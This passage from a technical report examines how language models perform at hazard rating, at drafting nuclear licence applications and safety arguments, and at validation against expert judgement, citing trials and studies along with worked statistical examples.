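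As with defect reports, average accuracy can hide the most dangerous mistake, here rating a level-e hazard too low. Recall on level e is the share of level-e hazards that a model rates as e. With only the rules added to the prompt, all six models had perfect recall on the standard wording, but some missed level-e hazards without the rules. With the rules, recall was also close to perfect on the engineer's wording, except that it dipped for DeepSeek's reasoning model when the prompt also included similar hazards retrieved from a database. These results are encouraging, but each set may have contained only a few level-e hazards. A model that rated everything as e would also have perfect recall, so a buyer should ask how many lesser hazards the model overrated.

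The models' written reasoning often departed from the standard's logic, sometimes even when the final level was right. For example, o4-mini raised a liquid-metal hazard from level d to level e because workers might not wear their protective equipment consistently. Under the standard, the chance of avoiding a hazard depends on features of the task such as speed and warning time, so inconsistent use of equipment should not change it.

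In its recorded reasoning, o3-mini graded two hazards identically, as serious, seldom and avoidable, but assigned level c to the first and level d to the second. The risk graph gives c for this combination. The reference answer for the second hazard was d, however, so o3-mini got credit for an answer that contradicted its own reasoning. A reviewer who checked only the final letter would have missed the error.

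### Dividing the work

That last mistake is avoidable, because the risk graph has eight combinations and a few lines of ordinary code can look up the level correctly. The same applies to multiplying frequencies, converting units and working through an event tree. The code gives the same result on every run, and an engineer can test it against hand calculations.

The model can then concentrate on extracting the inputs from documents. It should quote the passage that supports each one, and the prompt should allow "not stated" as an answer so that the model has an alternative to guessing. An engineer still has to read the passage, because the model may, for example, extract a normal operating range where the calculation needs a safety limit. For the pressure vessel, the work could be divided like this:

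| Input | What the model can extract | What an expert has to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outlet closes once in ten years | Reports of past closures, with dates | Which reports count, and whether the plant still runs the same way |
| Operator fails one time in 1,000 | Alarm procedure, staffing and time available | Whether operators can notice the alarm, understand it and reach the pump in time |
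| Relief valve fails one time in 100 | Test results for similar valves | Whether the tests resemble a real demand on this valve |
| Operator and valve fail independently | Connections, power supplies and maintenance crews they share | Whether anything else could disable both, and how often |

The expert's reasons need to be specific enough for somebody else to challenge. An estimate of "0.001, based on engineering judgement" is no better than a number from the model. If the expert instead writes "The operator has 20 minutes, the alarm is separate from the others, and crews practise this response twice a year", a reviewer can check all three claims and may find that one is false on the night shift.

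Experts disagree about such numbers too, particularly for human error, so a single value can give a false impression of precision. The program can help by repeating the calculation with each input ten times worse. For the vessel, a tenfold increase in the operator's error probability uses up the whole margin, so the company should ask for a second opinion on that probability. The program can also vary the share of valve failures that stop the alarm from sounding, but only after somebody notices the shared pipe and adds it to the calculation.

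## Using a model to draft licence applications and safety arguments

Once analysts have agreed how often a vessel might burst, someone has to write up the result for the regulator. Much of that text describes the plant, the limits that apply to it and where those limits come from. The rest is an argument that the plant is safe enough. A language model writes both in the same confident style. Recent trials suggest that it can be quite useful for description, but there is far less evidence that it can build a sound argument.

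### The Energy Department's trial

The US Department of Energy authorises experimental reactors on the basis of a "documented safety analysis". A company that wants to run the same design commercially needs a licence from the NRC, which has its own document structure. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had used Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, to convert one kind of document into the other. Microsoft and the Idaho and Argonne national laboratories also took part.

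According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), Gordian produced chapter 5 of a licence application for a generic high-temperature gas reactor, though FedScoop described the result as a whole application. Experts had already written the three main inputs: a preliminary safety analysis of that reactor, the safety analysis of the Idaho site, and the analysis of a facility there for testing small reactors. Gordian could also search the NRC's document database and the federal regulations.

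The tool uses retrieval and cites its sources. Before the model drafted anything, experts also wrote "skill modules", sets of instructions for each step of the drafting. The modules specified what each section had to contain and linked that content to the NRC's requirements. They required the model to state only what it could cite and to check its own work.

Gordian generated 208 pages in about a day, which the Department says would normally take a team four to six weeks. One expert then reviewed the draft for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. A Department spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Engineers usually give that label to the first issue of a document, which they expect to revise.

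The spokesperson also said that Gordian did not always distinguish a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. For example, the pressure vessel at the chemical works might normally run at 5 to 6 bar and have a safety limit of 8. If a draft gives 8 bar as the top of the operating range, operators may run the vessel with no margin. If it gives 6 bar as the safety limit, they will report a violation whenever the pressure briefly touches 6.5. A check for invented figures would miss both errors, because both numbers appear in the source documents.

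The trial shows that a model with good sources and detailed instructions can reorganise a finished analysis into the NRC's structure well enough for a specialist to consider the draft worth revising. The Department also reports that Gordian found missing and inconsistent information in the source documents. That may be the most valuable result, because an applicant can use a list of gaps even if they discard the whole draft.

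One reviewed draft can't establish an error rate, and the Department has not said how many errors the expert found or how long they would take to correct. A second expert might have found different errors. The reactor is also hypothetical, so the expert could compare the text with other documents but not with an actual plant. The task was to convert existing work, in which people had already identified the hazards and analysed the accidents.

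The comparison of one day with four to six weeks omits the time experts spent writing the skill modules, which applicants can reuse, and the time others will spend checking the draft. If each page contains five statements to check against a source, and each check takes five minutes, one person needs about 87 hours to check 208 pages. That is more than two working weeks, but still much less than the four to six weeks a team would take, provided that the draft needs little rewriting.

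The Department's claim that Gordian's output is "computed and verified, not inferred" is overstated. A program can compute a temperature, but a language model still writes the explanation of what it means, and confusing a limit with a range is an error in that explanation. The Department plans a pilot on a secure system, using approved safety analyses from willing participants. That will be a much better test, particularly if the Department publishes the errors.

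### A chapter with systems the reactor does not have

Idaho National Laboratory has published a fuller account of a similar trial in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a Microsoft drafting tool to write the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The chapter described the same kind of generic gas reactor inside a test facility built for reactors of up to 20 megawatts of heat. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, because the government cloud service did not yet offer anything newer.

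Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the chapter found that it described systems the reactor does not have, including emergency core cooling and control by boric acid, both of which belong to other types of reactor. It also gave a heat output of 600 megawatts, 30 times the facility's maximum. One analyst guessed that the model was generalising from larger gas reactors. In another passage, the model gave the containment building's leak rate as below 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the limit in the design document is 5,500.

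The reviewers also found leftover instructions, first-person remarks and scraps of conversation between the tool's AI agents. These look much worse than the incorrect leak rate of 10,500 but are less dangerous, because any reader will delete them. A reader who doesn't know the correct rate has no reason to doubt the figure.

Some of the trouble came from the retrieval software. The embedding model could not process tables or images, and many of the parameters were in tables. The researchers also varied the retrieval settings for one section. With the minimum relevance set at 20 per cent, the text included decontamination facilities and secondary control centres, which are common at nuclear sites but were not clearly in the sources. At 100 per cent, it omitted real details, such as the wind and snow loads. The low setting may therefore have added facilities to the plant description, and few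 engineers will look at that setting. Most settings produced only one sample each, so these are observations rather than measurements.

Newer models did much better. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same prompt format for the section on major structures and scored all three results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| | Microsoft tool with GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
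| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

Both newer models gave the correct leak rate. GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described it in detail and cited a section number for each piece of technical information.

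In the model's description, the protection system shuts the reactor down if two out of four channels call for it, but only three channels are listed, A, B and C. There may be a fourth elsewhere, or the preliminary design documents may contradict each other, in which case the model reported them faithfully. A reviewer who compares each sentence with its source could pass both statements. Somebody who knows protection systems would ask how many channels there are, because with only three, one failed channel leaves the system less margin than it would have with four.

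The analysts estimated that the GPT-4o draft would roughly halve the time needed to write the analysis. The researchers later call this saving "demonstrated", but nobody timed the work. The estimate is believable for a chapter that mostly describes a plant, since the draft supplies an outline and collects the references. It is also remarkable given the draft's faults, and suggests that analysts spend much of their time on routine writing.

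### Applications to raise a reactor's power

Another Idaho project dealt with existing plants. An operator that wants to run a reactor at higher power must ask the NRC to amend the plant's licence and show that its safety systems can cope with the additional power. The NRC has approved 172 such increases since the 1970s. The applications are public and rather alike, so this work ought to suit a language model.

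*The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications for Regulatory Knowledge* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether models could answer questions about the documents. The best models of the time were up to 100 per cent accurate, but they typically took eight minutes per question, and slightly rewording a question could produce a wrong answer. None of the less advanced models scored above 60 per cent on 450 questions that a program had generated from one application.

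In one test, the model had to find facts in about 7,000 pages on the Joseph M. Farley plant in Alabama. The researchers sorted its failures into four types: the search retrieved the wrong document, the model did not verify that the source text was accurate, it used knowledge from its training instead of the retrieved passage, or it made something up. Better search helps with the first type. The third is harder to deal with because the draft may cite the right document for a fact that came from the model's training.

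To draft a whole application, the researchers divided earlier applications into the 82 sections of the NRC's outline. For each section, they gave the model the matching sections from other plants' applications and asked it to write one for Farley. They also fine-tuned a small model by training it further on NRC documents. This improved the drafts, but statistical tests showed no benefit from retrieval.

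That result is surprising, and the measure may largely explain it. Apart from an expert's spot checks, the researchers compared each draft with Farley's real application by cosine similarity, which is higher when two texts are more alike. As with the HAZOP worksheets, a high score does not mean that the text is true of the plant. Byron, another plant in the study, has two emergency diesel generators for each reactor, whereas Farley has five for its two reactors. A Farley draft that kept Byron's sentence about generators would give the wrong number but still closely resemble an approved application. Retrieval is supposed to prevent that mistake, yet it would barely lower the similarity score.

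### Making the documents the authority

A third Idaho design, described by Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear in *From Data to Evidence*, uses the software around the model to try to prevent these failures. It treats the chain of evidence, rather than the language model, as authoritative, so the model may put evidence into words but may not supply any. They used the design to draft 53 sections of the safety analysis report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University, drawing on about 140 documents.

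The software first divides the documents into passages and attaches to each a record of the document's name, page, section and loading time. This record stays with the passage through to the draft. The software also marks each document as current, superseded or only guidance, and searches the current ones first. A knowledge graph, which is a database of links, connects passages to the components and regulations they mention.

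Before the model writes anything, the software compares the retrieved passages with the topics that the NRC requires in that section. It warns the analyst about any topic without evidence, so she can add the missing document. Experts can also mark a system as not applicable, such as emergency core cooling, which the research reactor doesn't have. The software then inserts a short statement saying so instead of having the model write the section. This would have prevented the imaginary cooling system in GPT-4o's chapter.

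The model then has to cite a passage for each factual claim and write a marker wherever it lacks information. A program compares every sentence with the retrieved passages and flags any sentence that resembles none of them. An optional second model judges the flagged sentences. Finally, another program checks for conflicts between sections, such as a reactor power of 5 watts in one and 5.5 watts in another.

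This is the best of the Idaho designs for a dutyholder to copy, because it makes gaps visible and leaves a trail for the reviewer. However, its check on individual sentences is weaker than it first appears, because the program flags a sentence only if its highest similarity to any passage is below 0.30. A sentence that nearly copies its source but changes a leak rate from 5,500 to 10,500, or drops a "not", will probably score far above that. The second model checks only flagged sentences, so it would skip this one. The search for conflicts can catch the wrong leak rate if another section gives the right one, but not if the same error appears in both.

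An ordinary program that compares the number and unit in each sentence with the cited passage would catch many of these errors. It would miss the chemical works' outdated drawing, which the document register would list as current because nobody had issued a new one.

### Whether faster writing removes the thinking

Guerra and Khlaaf raise a more basic objection, which better software can't settle, in a report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that developers misunderstand the purpose of licensing, which is to make the people responsible for a risk understand and control it. Those people reason about what could go wrong, compare possible designs and explain why the one they chose is safe. The documents record that reasoning, so using a tool to produce them without the reasoning defeats the purpose of licensing.

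Guerra and Khlaaf illustrate this with a Microsoft presentation in which a user asks a model to describe a picture of an intake well from a nuclear plant's licence renewal application. In their view, somebody who needs a model to explain the picture isn't qualified to work on the application.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes between good safety cases that people produce because they struggle and those they produce in spite of struggling. Trying to write down why two protections are independent can improve a safety case, unlike spending an afternoon on paragraph numbers. An engineer who has to describe where the relief valve and the automatic trip sense the pressure may notice that both use the same pipe. If she instead reads a finished paragraph that calls them independent, she doesn't have to check where they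 sense the pressure.

The developers reply that their approach keeps people in charge. The Department of Energy describes it as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Its spokesperson told Nuclear News that the office wants models to write first drafts so that experts can spend their time refining and reviewing them. The spokesperson also argued that Gordian can reveal inconsistencies that several rounds of human review might miss.

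This is a fairly good reply for the Gordian trial itself. The experts had done their reasoning in the source documents, and converting these into another format is mostly useless struggle. Guerra and Khlaaf go too far when they say such tools cannot help licensing achieve its purpose, since an engineer who spends less time on formatting can spend more on the analysis. But their objection is hard to answer when a company asks a model to justify a design that nobody has yet thought through. An expert who validates that text may correct every figure in it without ever considering an alternative design.

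They also expect that careful review will take longer than writing the documents without AI, because experts have to resist their tendency to trust fluent text. Their evidence is indirect and comes from a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools. The Idaho analysts, by contrast, estimated a 50 per cent saving. The trial studied another profession using older tools, the Idaho estimate is an impression, and neither measured how long it takes to write a licence document and get it approved. A company could measure this on its own applications, and count the corrections and the regulator's follow-up questions.

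### How engineers set out a safety argument

Many engineers draw their safety arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle contains a goal, which is a claim such as "the vessel is safe against overpressure". A parallelogram contains a strategy, which is a way of dividing that claim into smaller ones. The strategy might be to consider each protection separately, and then whether they could fail together. This gives three smaller goals: the relief valve fails at most one time in 100, the automatic trip fails at most one time in 100, and the two fail independently. Circles at the bottom refer to evidence, such as test records. Other shapes hold context and assumptions, such as the vessel's pressure limit of 8 bar.

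A safety case can run to hundreds of pages and refer to hundreds of documents, and the diagram lets a reviewer see at a glance whether a claim has any evidence under it. But the diagram doesn't show whether that evidence supports the claim. A model can produce a perfectly formed diagram in which every claim leads to evidence that doesn't support it.

### Filling in patterns and looking for defeaters

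Engineers often reuse the structure of an earlier argument as a pattern, with blanks for the details. In a common pattern, the main claim is that a system is safe because its designers have controlled every identified hazard, and each hazard has its own branch. *SmartGSN* (2024) presents an online tool for filling in these patterns. The user chooses GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo, and the tool gives the model the pattern in a formal notation, along with information about the system. The model generates the argument, which the user can refine.

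Patterns reduce the risk that a model omits a standard part of the argument, such as the claim of independence. They also make the model more likely to fill blanks that should stay empty. If the pattern requires evidence of independence and the sources contain none, the model may insert the closest thing it finds, such as a statement that two manufacturers supplied the valve and the trip. The tool should let the model leave the blank open, as the Idaho design does with its markers for missing information. If the hazards are already in a database, an ordinary program can create a branch for each one without a language model.

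The other use is to search an existing argument for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or an inference in a safety case. For example, "Solids could block the pipe that both protections use" is a defeater for the claim that the valve and the trip fail independently. As with suggested hazards, an expert can reject wrong defeaters quickly. This makes the use safer than having the model write the argument, as long as nobody treats a short list as proof that few doubts remain.

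The best-known kind of result comes from a safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions in the argument, and people compared its answers with an existing list. The model fully identified more than half of the defeaters on that list. Other researchers found that models produced the wrong number of defeaters, although the right number is hard to determine.

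Some published "defeaters" are really component failures, such as a loss of power, that a hazard analysis should already have found. If a model reviewing the safety argument finds a power failure that the hazard analysis missed, that is useful, but the company ought to correct the hazard analysis as well as the argument.

### The NASA survey

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA engineers Graydon and Lehman looked for scientific support for these proposals and found 14 works. Seven proposed using LLMs to generate arguments or parts of them, six to generate defeaters, and four to translate parts of arguments into formal logic or a similar form. Some works proposed more than one use. Only eight described a test of whether the idea works, and these tests were of three kinds.

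Researchers tested a model's knowledge of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) by asking, for example, which elements a GSN diagram contains and whether one goal can have several others beneath it. The answers are in manuals on the internet, so a model that recites them has given little evidence that it can argue for a vessel's safety.

Replication checks are more demanding. In these checks, which include the collider test, researchers asked a model to reproduce part of an argument, or a list of defeaters, that people had already written. The human versions came from papers that predated the models' training data, so the models may have remembered them. The examples were small academic ones that lacked much of what a real safety case needs. For defeaters, matching also gives a model no credit for finding a valid doubt that the human authors overlooked.

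Comparative studies tested several models or prompts against each other, usually with the same kind of human-written reference. A developer can learn from them which prompt works better, but not whether it is good enough or beats an engineer working alone.

Graydon and Lehman conclude that there was no evidence that models have an ability that would carry over to full safety arguments in any field, though they don't claim to have proved that models lack it. They also ask what a company should compare a model with. If models work by absorbing common patterns of argument and common defeaters, the company could instead give its engineers a collection of patterns and a checklist of defeaters. That would cost very little, and no published test had shown that a model does better. They add that supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument.

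The survey predates the Idaho trials of 2026, which address part of it. These trials were much closer to real work than a quiz about rectangles. Sinha Roy and colleagues used engineering documents on a hypothetical reactor and a new chapter format with no public examples, so GPT-4o could not have reproduced a finished chapter from its training data. Safety analysts judged the result as they would a colleague's draft.

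However, the trial mostly tested description, and GPT-4o also produced description when the task called for reasoning. Reviewers complained that the section meant to set out the method for developing the safety case described individual systems instead, and that the section meant to explain briefly how the plant meets its fundamental safety functions gave too much detail about systems. A newer model may do better, but the comparison with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered only the section on major structures, which contains hardly any argument.

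A convincing test would start with a complete safety case that no model has seen. Researchers would remove some of its evidence, add a few false assumptions, and measure how many of these faults engineers find with and without a model's help. The test would also include arguments written by the model, which may contain faults that people would not think to plant.

### What a correct citation leaves open

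All the drafting tools described here rely on citations to make their output checkable. Some citation errors are obvious: the cited document may not exist, or may not contain what is attributed to it. Better software will make these errors rarer, but even when a citation is accurate, the evidence may not support the claim inferred from it.

In the following argument for the pressure vessel, every document exists and the model has reported each of them correctly.

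| Claim | Cited evidence | Why the claim does not follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The relief valve fails no more than one time in 100 | The valve opened in all 20 tests | 20 tests are too few |
| The relief valve protects the vessel | The valve opens at 10 bar | Corrosion has lowered the vessel's limit to 8 bar |
| The valve and the trip fail independently | Different manufacturers supplied them | Both sense pressure through the same pipe |

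The first row looks like the strongest. But consider a much worse valve that fails one time in 20. The chance that it opens in 20 tests out of 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so more than a third of such bad valves would produce the same spotless record. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the valve fails no more than one time in 100, the company needs about 300 tests without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for a model's error rate. A reviewer who opens the test report will find the 20 successes exactly where the citation puts them. Only somebody who asks how many tests the claim requires will see the problem.

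A reviewer would need a fact from another document to find the problem in the second row, and someone would have to inspect the pipes to find the one in the third. A text-similarity check would pass all three rows, since the claim and evidence in each are about the same equipment. A second model might well detect the problem in the first row, because standard textbooks cover the statistics. It could not detect the problem in the third unless its sources showed the shared pipe.

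Engineers can make these gaps easier to see by requiring each claim to come with a sentence explaining why its evidence is sufficient. For the valve, it might read, "Twenty successful tests are enough because the manufacturer has 400 more on the same type of valve in similar service." That sentence can be wrong, and a model can write a plausible one in a second. But it gives the reviewer something specific to question, such as whether the manufacturer's tests used a liquid that leaves solids in the pipe.

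## Measuring the output against expert judgement

Engineers can check individual claims in a safety case, but a company that plans to use a model for hundreds of worksheets also needs to know how often the output is wrong and how much it leaves out. There is no definitive set of correct answers to compare the output with. Siddique gives three reasons, which also apply to analyses done by people. The right severity rating depends on where a system operates, nobody can confirm before an accident that a list of hazards is complete, and experienced engineers legitimately disagree. He expects five of them to draw five different fault trees for the same system.

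The best substitute is a list that experts have drawn up and debated. The comparison is fair only if the model's answers did not influence the list, so it matters a great deal whether the experts finish it before they see those answers.

### A validation exercise

Suppose the waterworks wants to know whether a model's HAZOP drafts are good enough to use at its other sites. It could find out like this:

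1. The company fixes the model's version, prompts and document store, and writes down the result it would accept.
2. A coordinator, who will not judge any of the output, draws a random sample of plant sections and adds every section where a failure could kill or poison people.
3. A first group of domain experts analyses these sections before seeing anything from the model. They have the model's documents and can also visit the site.
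4. The company runs the model five times on each section and keeps all five outputs.
5. The coordinator puts everybody's rows into one format, removes the authorship and shuffles them.
6. A second group of experts judges each row as valid, valid after correction or invalid, and grades its severity. Two of them judge each row separately.
7. The second group settles its disagreements and records the reasons along with the original votes.

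The site visits in step 3 should be kept, even though they are easy to cut. If the experts work only from the drawings, they may miss the siphon from the chlorine tank, as the model did, and the comparison would then show perfect agreement on that part of the plant.

Hiding the authorship is hard because models have a recognisable style. The coordinator can rewrite all the rows in similarly short, plain wording and, once the judges have scored them, ask the judges to guess which ones came from the model. If they guess far better than chance, they may have scored the model's rows more harshly or more leniently than their colleagues' rows.

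The middle category in step 6 matters because many rows fall into it. Siddique cites a study in which about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 generated needed expert correction. A supplier and a sceptic could disagree about whether to count these as successes or failures, so the company should report them separately.

The judges' recorded reasons are often more useful than their verdicts. One judge may reject "dosing line freezes" because the pump room is heated, while another accepts it because she remembers the heating failing two winters ago. Her reason settles the dispute and is also a fact about the plant that belongs in the document store.

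The judges can also accept a row that only the model proposed, which the defeater tests in Graydon and Lehman's survey did not allow for.

### How far the experts agree

The numbers in the worked examples below are invented. Two judges look at 100 rows. They both accept 30, both reject 50 and disagree about 20. Each judge accepts 10 of those 20 that the other rejects.

They agree on 80 per cent of the rows, but some of that would happen by luck. Each judge accepts 40 rows in 100. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, they would both accept 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the rows and both reject 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent, so they would agree on 52 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

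κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Until the judges settle the 20 disputed rows, the share of valid rows could be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent, so a score of 42 per cent for a new version does not show that it is better than an old one that scored 38. A low kappa can also be a sign that the question is badly worded. For example, one judge may reject any hazard that already has a safeguard, while the other accepts it. The group should then agree on a definition and judge a fresh batch.

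Kappa can mislead when somebody reports it alone. In all three cases here the judges agree on 80 rows out of 100:

| Both accept | Both reject | Only judge A accepts | Only judge B accepts | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 75 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.22 |

In the second case, judge A is clearly more lenient, yet kappa is slightly higher. In the third, most rows are valid, so the judges would often agree by chance, and kappa drops sharply. A company should publish the four counts and avoid comparing kappas from samples with very different shares of valid rows.

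### Hazards that nobody found

Precision, the share of listed rows that are valid, was 19 to 37 per cent in the test of four models on HAZOP worksheets. Recall, the share of all valid hazards that the model lists, is harder to measure because nobody knows the total. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake, gives a rough estimate of that total.

Say the first group of experts finds 40 valid hazards and the model finds 50, with 25 on both lists. Together they have found 65. The experts found 25 of the model's 50, which is half. If they also found half of all the hazards there are, the total is

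40 × 50 / 25 = 80,

and 15 hazards are on neither list.

This works only if a hazard that the experts find is no more likely than any other to be on the model's list. In practice, some hazards are obvious to everybody. Suppose the plant has 140 hazards, of which 20 are obvious and appear on both lists. Of the other 120, the experts find 20 and the model finds 30, with five in common by chance. The experts again have 40 hazards and the model 50, with 25 on both lists, but this time 75 hazards are missing from both.

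Shared blind spots also lower the estimate. The model was trained on texts by engineers who think much like the experts, and both lists start from the same drawings. A hazard that neither the model nor the experts could have found is missing from all three counts. The estimate of 80 is therefore probably too low, and "about 15 missing" should never appear in a safety case as an upper limit.

The model's recall is 77 per cent against the 65 known hazards, 63 per cent against the estimated total of 80, and 36 per cent against the pessimistic total of 140. Suppliers will tend to quote the highest figure.

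Siddique has a formula that shows how much the blind spots matter. He imagines three experts who each find 85 per cent of the hazards and a model that finds 65 per cent, all working separately. If their misses were independent, all four would overlook the same hazard only about once in 1,000:

0.15³ × 0.35 ≈ 0.001.

He then assumes, in effect, that 30 per cent of hazards are open to a shared blind spot and that everybody misses the same 40 per cent of those. The four now overlook about 12 per cent of all hazards, nearly all because of the blind spots, so adding a fourth or fifth similar expert would hardly change the result. As with his other figures, nobody has measured these in practice.

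People with different knowledge can help more. The waterworks might ask its operators for ten hazards from their own experience. If four of the ten are on neither list, perhaps 40 per cent of the hazards are missing, not the 19 per cent first estimated. Ten is a small sample, but four new hazards would be a good reason to keep looking.

Two runs of the same model are a very poor choice for the two lists. If each run finds 50 hazards and they share 45, the formula estimates a total of about 56, of which the runs have already found 55. The analysis then looks almost complete, but only because the runs repeated each other.

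Even with independent lists, the coordinator has to decide which entries describe the same hazard. If she matches entries loosely and finds 30 in common instead of 25, the estimate of missing hazards falls from 15 to about 7. If she matches them strictly and finds 20, the estimate rises to 30. She should write down her matching rule before she sees the lists.

### Errors left in a draft

For a drafted chapter, the company mostly wants to know how many statements are wrong. The arithmetic is the same as for the relief valve's tests. If 3 per cent of a draft's statements are wrong, a random check of 100 statements will turn up no errors about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A reviewer who finds no errors in such a check can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. A 208-page draft with five checkable statements per page could still contain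 around 30 wrong statements. If she had found one error, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 4.7 per cent.

The sampled statements have to come from all parts of the draft, because the first 100 are mostly introduction, where errors rarely cause harm. Errors also cluster. If the model misreads one table, every value from it may be wrong, so 100 statements from ten tables provide much less evidence of the draft's accuracy than 100 unrelated ones. Safety limits are too important to sample, so the reviewer should check every one and use sampling for the rest of the statements.

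A clean sample also assumes that the reviewer notices an error when she reads it. The company can test this by planting errors. A colleague puts 20 mistakes into a copy of the draft, and the reviewer, who knows that there are some but not where, finds 14 of them. She also finds 35 real errors. If she catches real errors at the same rate of 70 per cent, the draft had

35 / 0.7 = 50

real errors, and about 15 are still in it.

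Twenty planted errors give only a rough idea of her detection rate. It could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent, which puts the number of remaining errors between about 5 and 42. If she had found 70 of 100 planted errors, the range for remaining errors would shrink to roughly 9 to 23, but few drafts have room for 100 believable mistakes.

The planted errors have to be as hard to notice as the model's own. A pressure in the wrong unit is easy to catch, whereas a dropped "not", or an alarm that depends on the failed instrument, is much harder. Suppose the reviewer finds 70 per cent of the planted errors and 35 real ones. That rate implies that 15 real errors remain, but if she has found only half of the real errors, 35 remain. The colleague who plants the errors should also delete a few correct rows to see whether she notices omissions. Afterwards somebody has to remove every planted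 error, most safely by transferring the reviewer's corrections to the untouched original.

### Weighting by severity

A simple count gives equal weight to a hazard that could poison a town and one that could cause a small leak. Suppose the second group of experts accepts 40 hazards, two of which could kill people, and the company compares two models. In the last column, each deadly hazard counts as 100 minor ones.

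| | Deadly hazards found | Minor hazards found | Share of all hazards | Weighted share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 2 of 2 | 28 of 38 | 75% | 96% |
| Model B | 1 of 2 | 38 of 38 | 98% | 58% |

On the plain count, model B looks close to perfect. It has missed the siphon.

The weight of 100 is a judgement, and 10 or 1,000 would also be defensible. Alongside the weighted score, the company should therefore list each deadly hazard that a model missed, so that readers see it even when the score is high. It should also list serious errors in a draft separately, because writing "10 bar" instead of "8 bar" matters more than any number of misspelt valve names.

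Model A's record on deadly hazards is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample contained only two. A model that found each such hazard only 22 per cent of the time would still find both about once in 20 tests. This is why step 2 adds all the dangerous sections to the sample, and why a company with several sites should pool their worst hazards into one test set.

The second group must grade severity for its own plant, and before it learns who found what. A supplier's grades come from a different plant, and severity depends on the setting. In an example from Siddique, an unexpected arm movement by a robot is a low-severity event in a supervised factory cell but a critical one in the home of somebody with dementia.

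### Running the model several times

Most benchmarks ask a model many different questions, once each. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues that these benchmarks miss failures that appear only when people repeat the same prompt. He borrows from reliability engineering, where testers run one component many times to see how often it fails.

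The waterworks exercise needs repeated runs for the same reason, but the company has to score them the way its engineers will use the tool. If a model lists a certain hazard in 60 per cent of its runs, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of five runs will include it. A company that pools five runs for the test and then gives its engineers one run at a time will badly overestimate how many hazards they will see. Giving the engineers all five runs is an easy way to find more hazards, though not those the model never lists, but they then have five sets of invalid rows to read.

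Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, measured how much STPA results vary from run to run. They gave five models from 2024 and 2025 the same instructions for three systems: a car's emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The researchers repeated the test on four of the models with different seeds (numbers that steer the random choice of tokens), and the counts varied by 12 per cent or less in 11 of 12 cases. The choice of model therefore affected the count far more than the seed did. The counts don't show which model was better, because no expert judged how many of the 183 were valid.

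Runs can also produce similar totals but cover different safety principles. The researchers had models analyse a description of the STPA tool itself, three times under each of five sets of instructions, and checked which of 29 safety principles each analysis covered. Under the fullest instructions, the number of unsafe control actions varied by only 2.4 per cent, but agreement between runs about which principles came up was the lowest of the five sets, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings) of 0.54. Another set of instructions gave a kappa of 0.82, although its counts varied by about 15 per cent. Three runs are not many, but a company that compared only totals would have wrongly judged the fullest instructions to be the more consistent of the two.

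The measured agreement between two analyses also depends on how a program matches their items. The tool at first compared identifiers and found no agreement, because the models had given the same controllers different names. Matching by shared words raised the agreement, and matching by sentence embeddings then raised it by another 43 to 61 percentage points for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. The same pair of analyses can therefore score 30 per cent or 80 per cent for consistency, so a buyer needs to know which matching method the supplier used. Embeddings probably overstate agreement, as the similarity scores for HAZOP worksheets did.

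Tetteh and colleagues also withdrew one of their early findings. In an exploratory run, the strongest instructions seemed to produce full coverage of the principles for AI tools, but the effect disappeared when the team repeated the test under controlled settings. Many published results on models and hazard analysis also rest on a single run.

Consistency may also differ between kinds of hazard. According to Siddique, *From hallucinations to hazards*, a 2026 paper in Safety Science, reports significant variability across categories of safety-critical hazard. The waterworks should therefore report its results separately for chemical releases, electrical faults and staff mistakes, because a good average could hide a poor result for one of them.

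Some researchers use the variation between answers as a warning sign. *Case study on detecting LLM hallucinations based on self-consistency across multiple responses* (Kobayashi, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2026) investigated this for road-bridge inspections. A program compares several answers to the same question, so nobody has to prepare correct answers first. This makes sense for invented figures, because a model that makes up a leak rate will often make up a different one next time. But the vessel's old limit of 10 bar is in the drawing, so the model will probably give it in every run and the comparison will miss the error.

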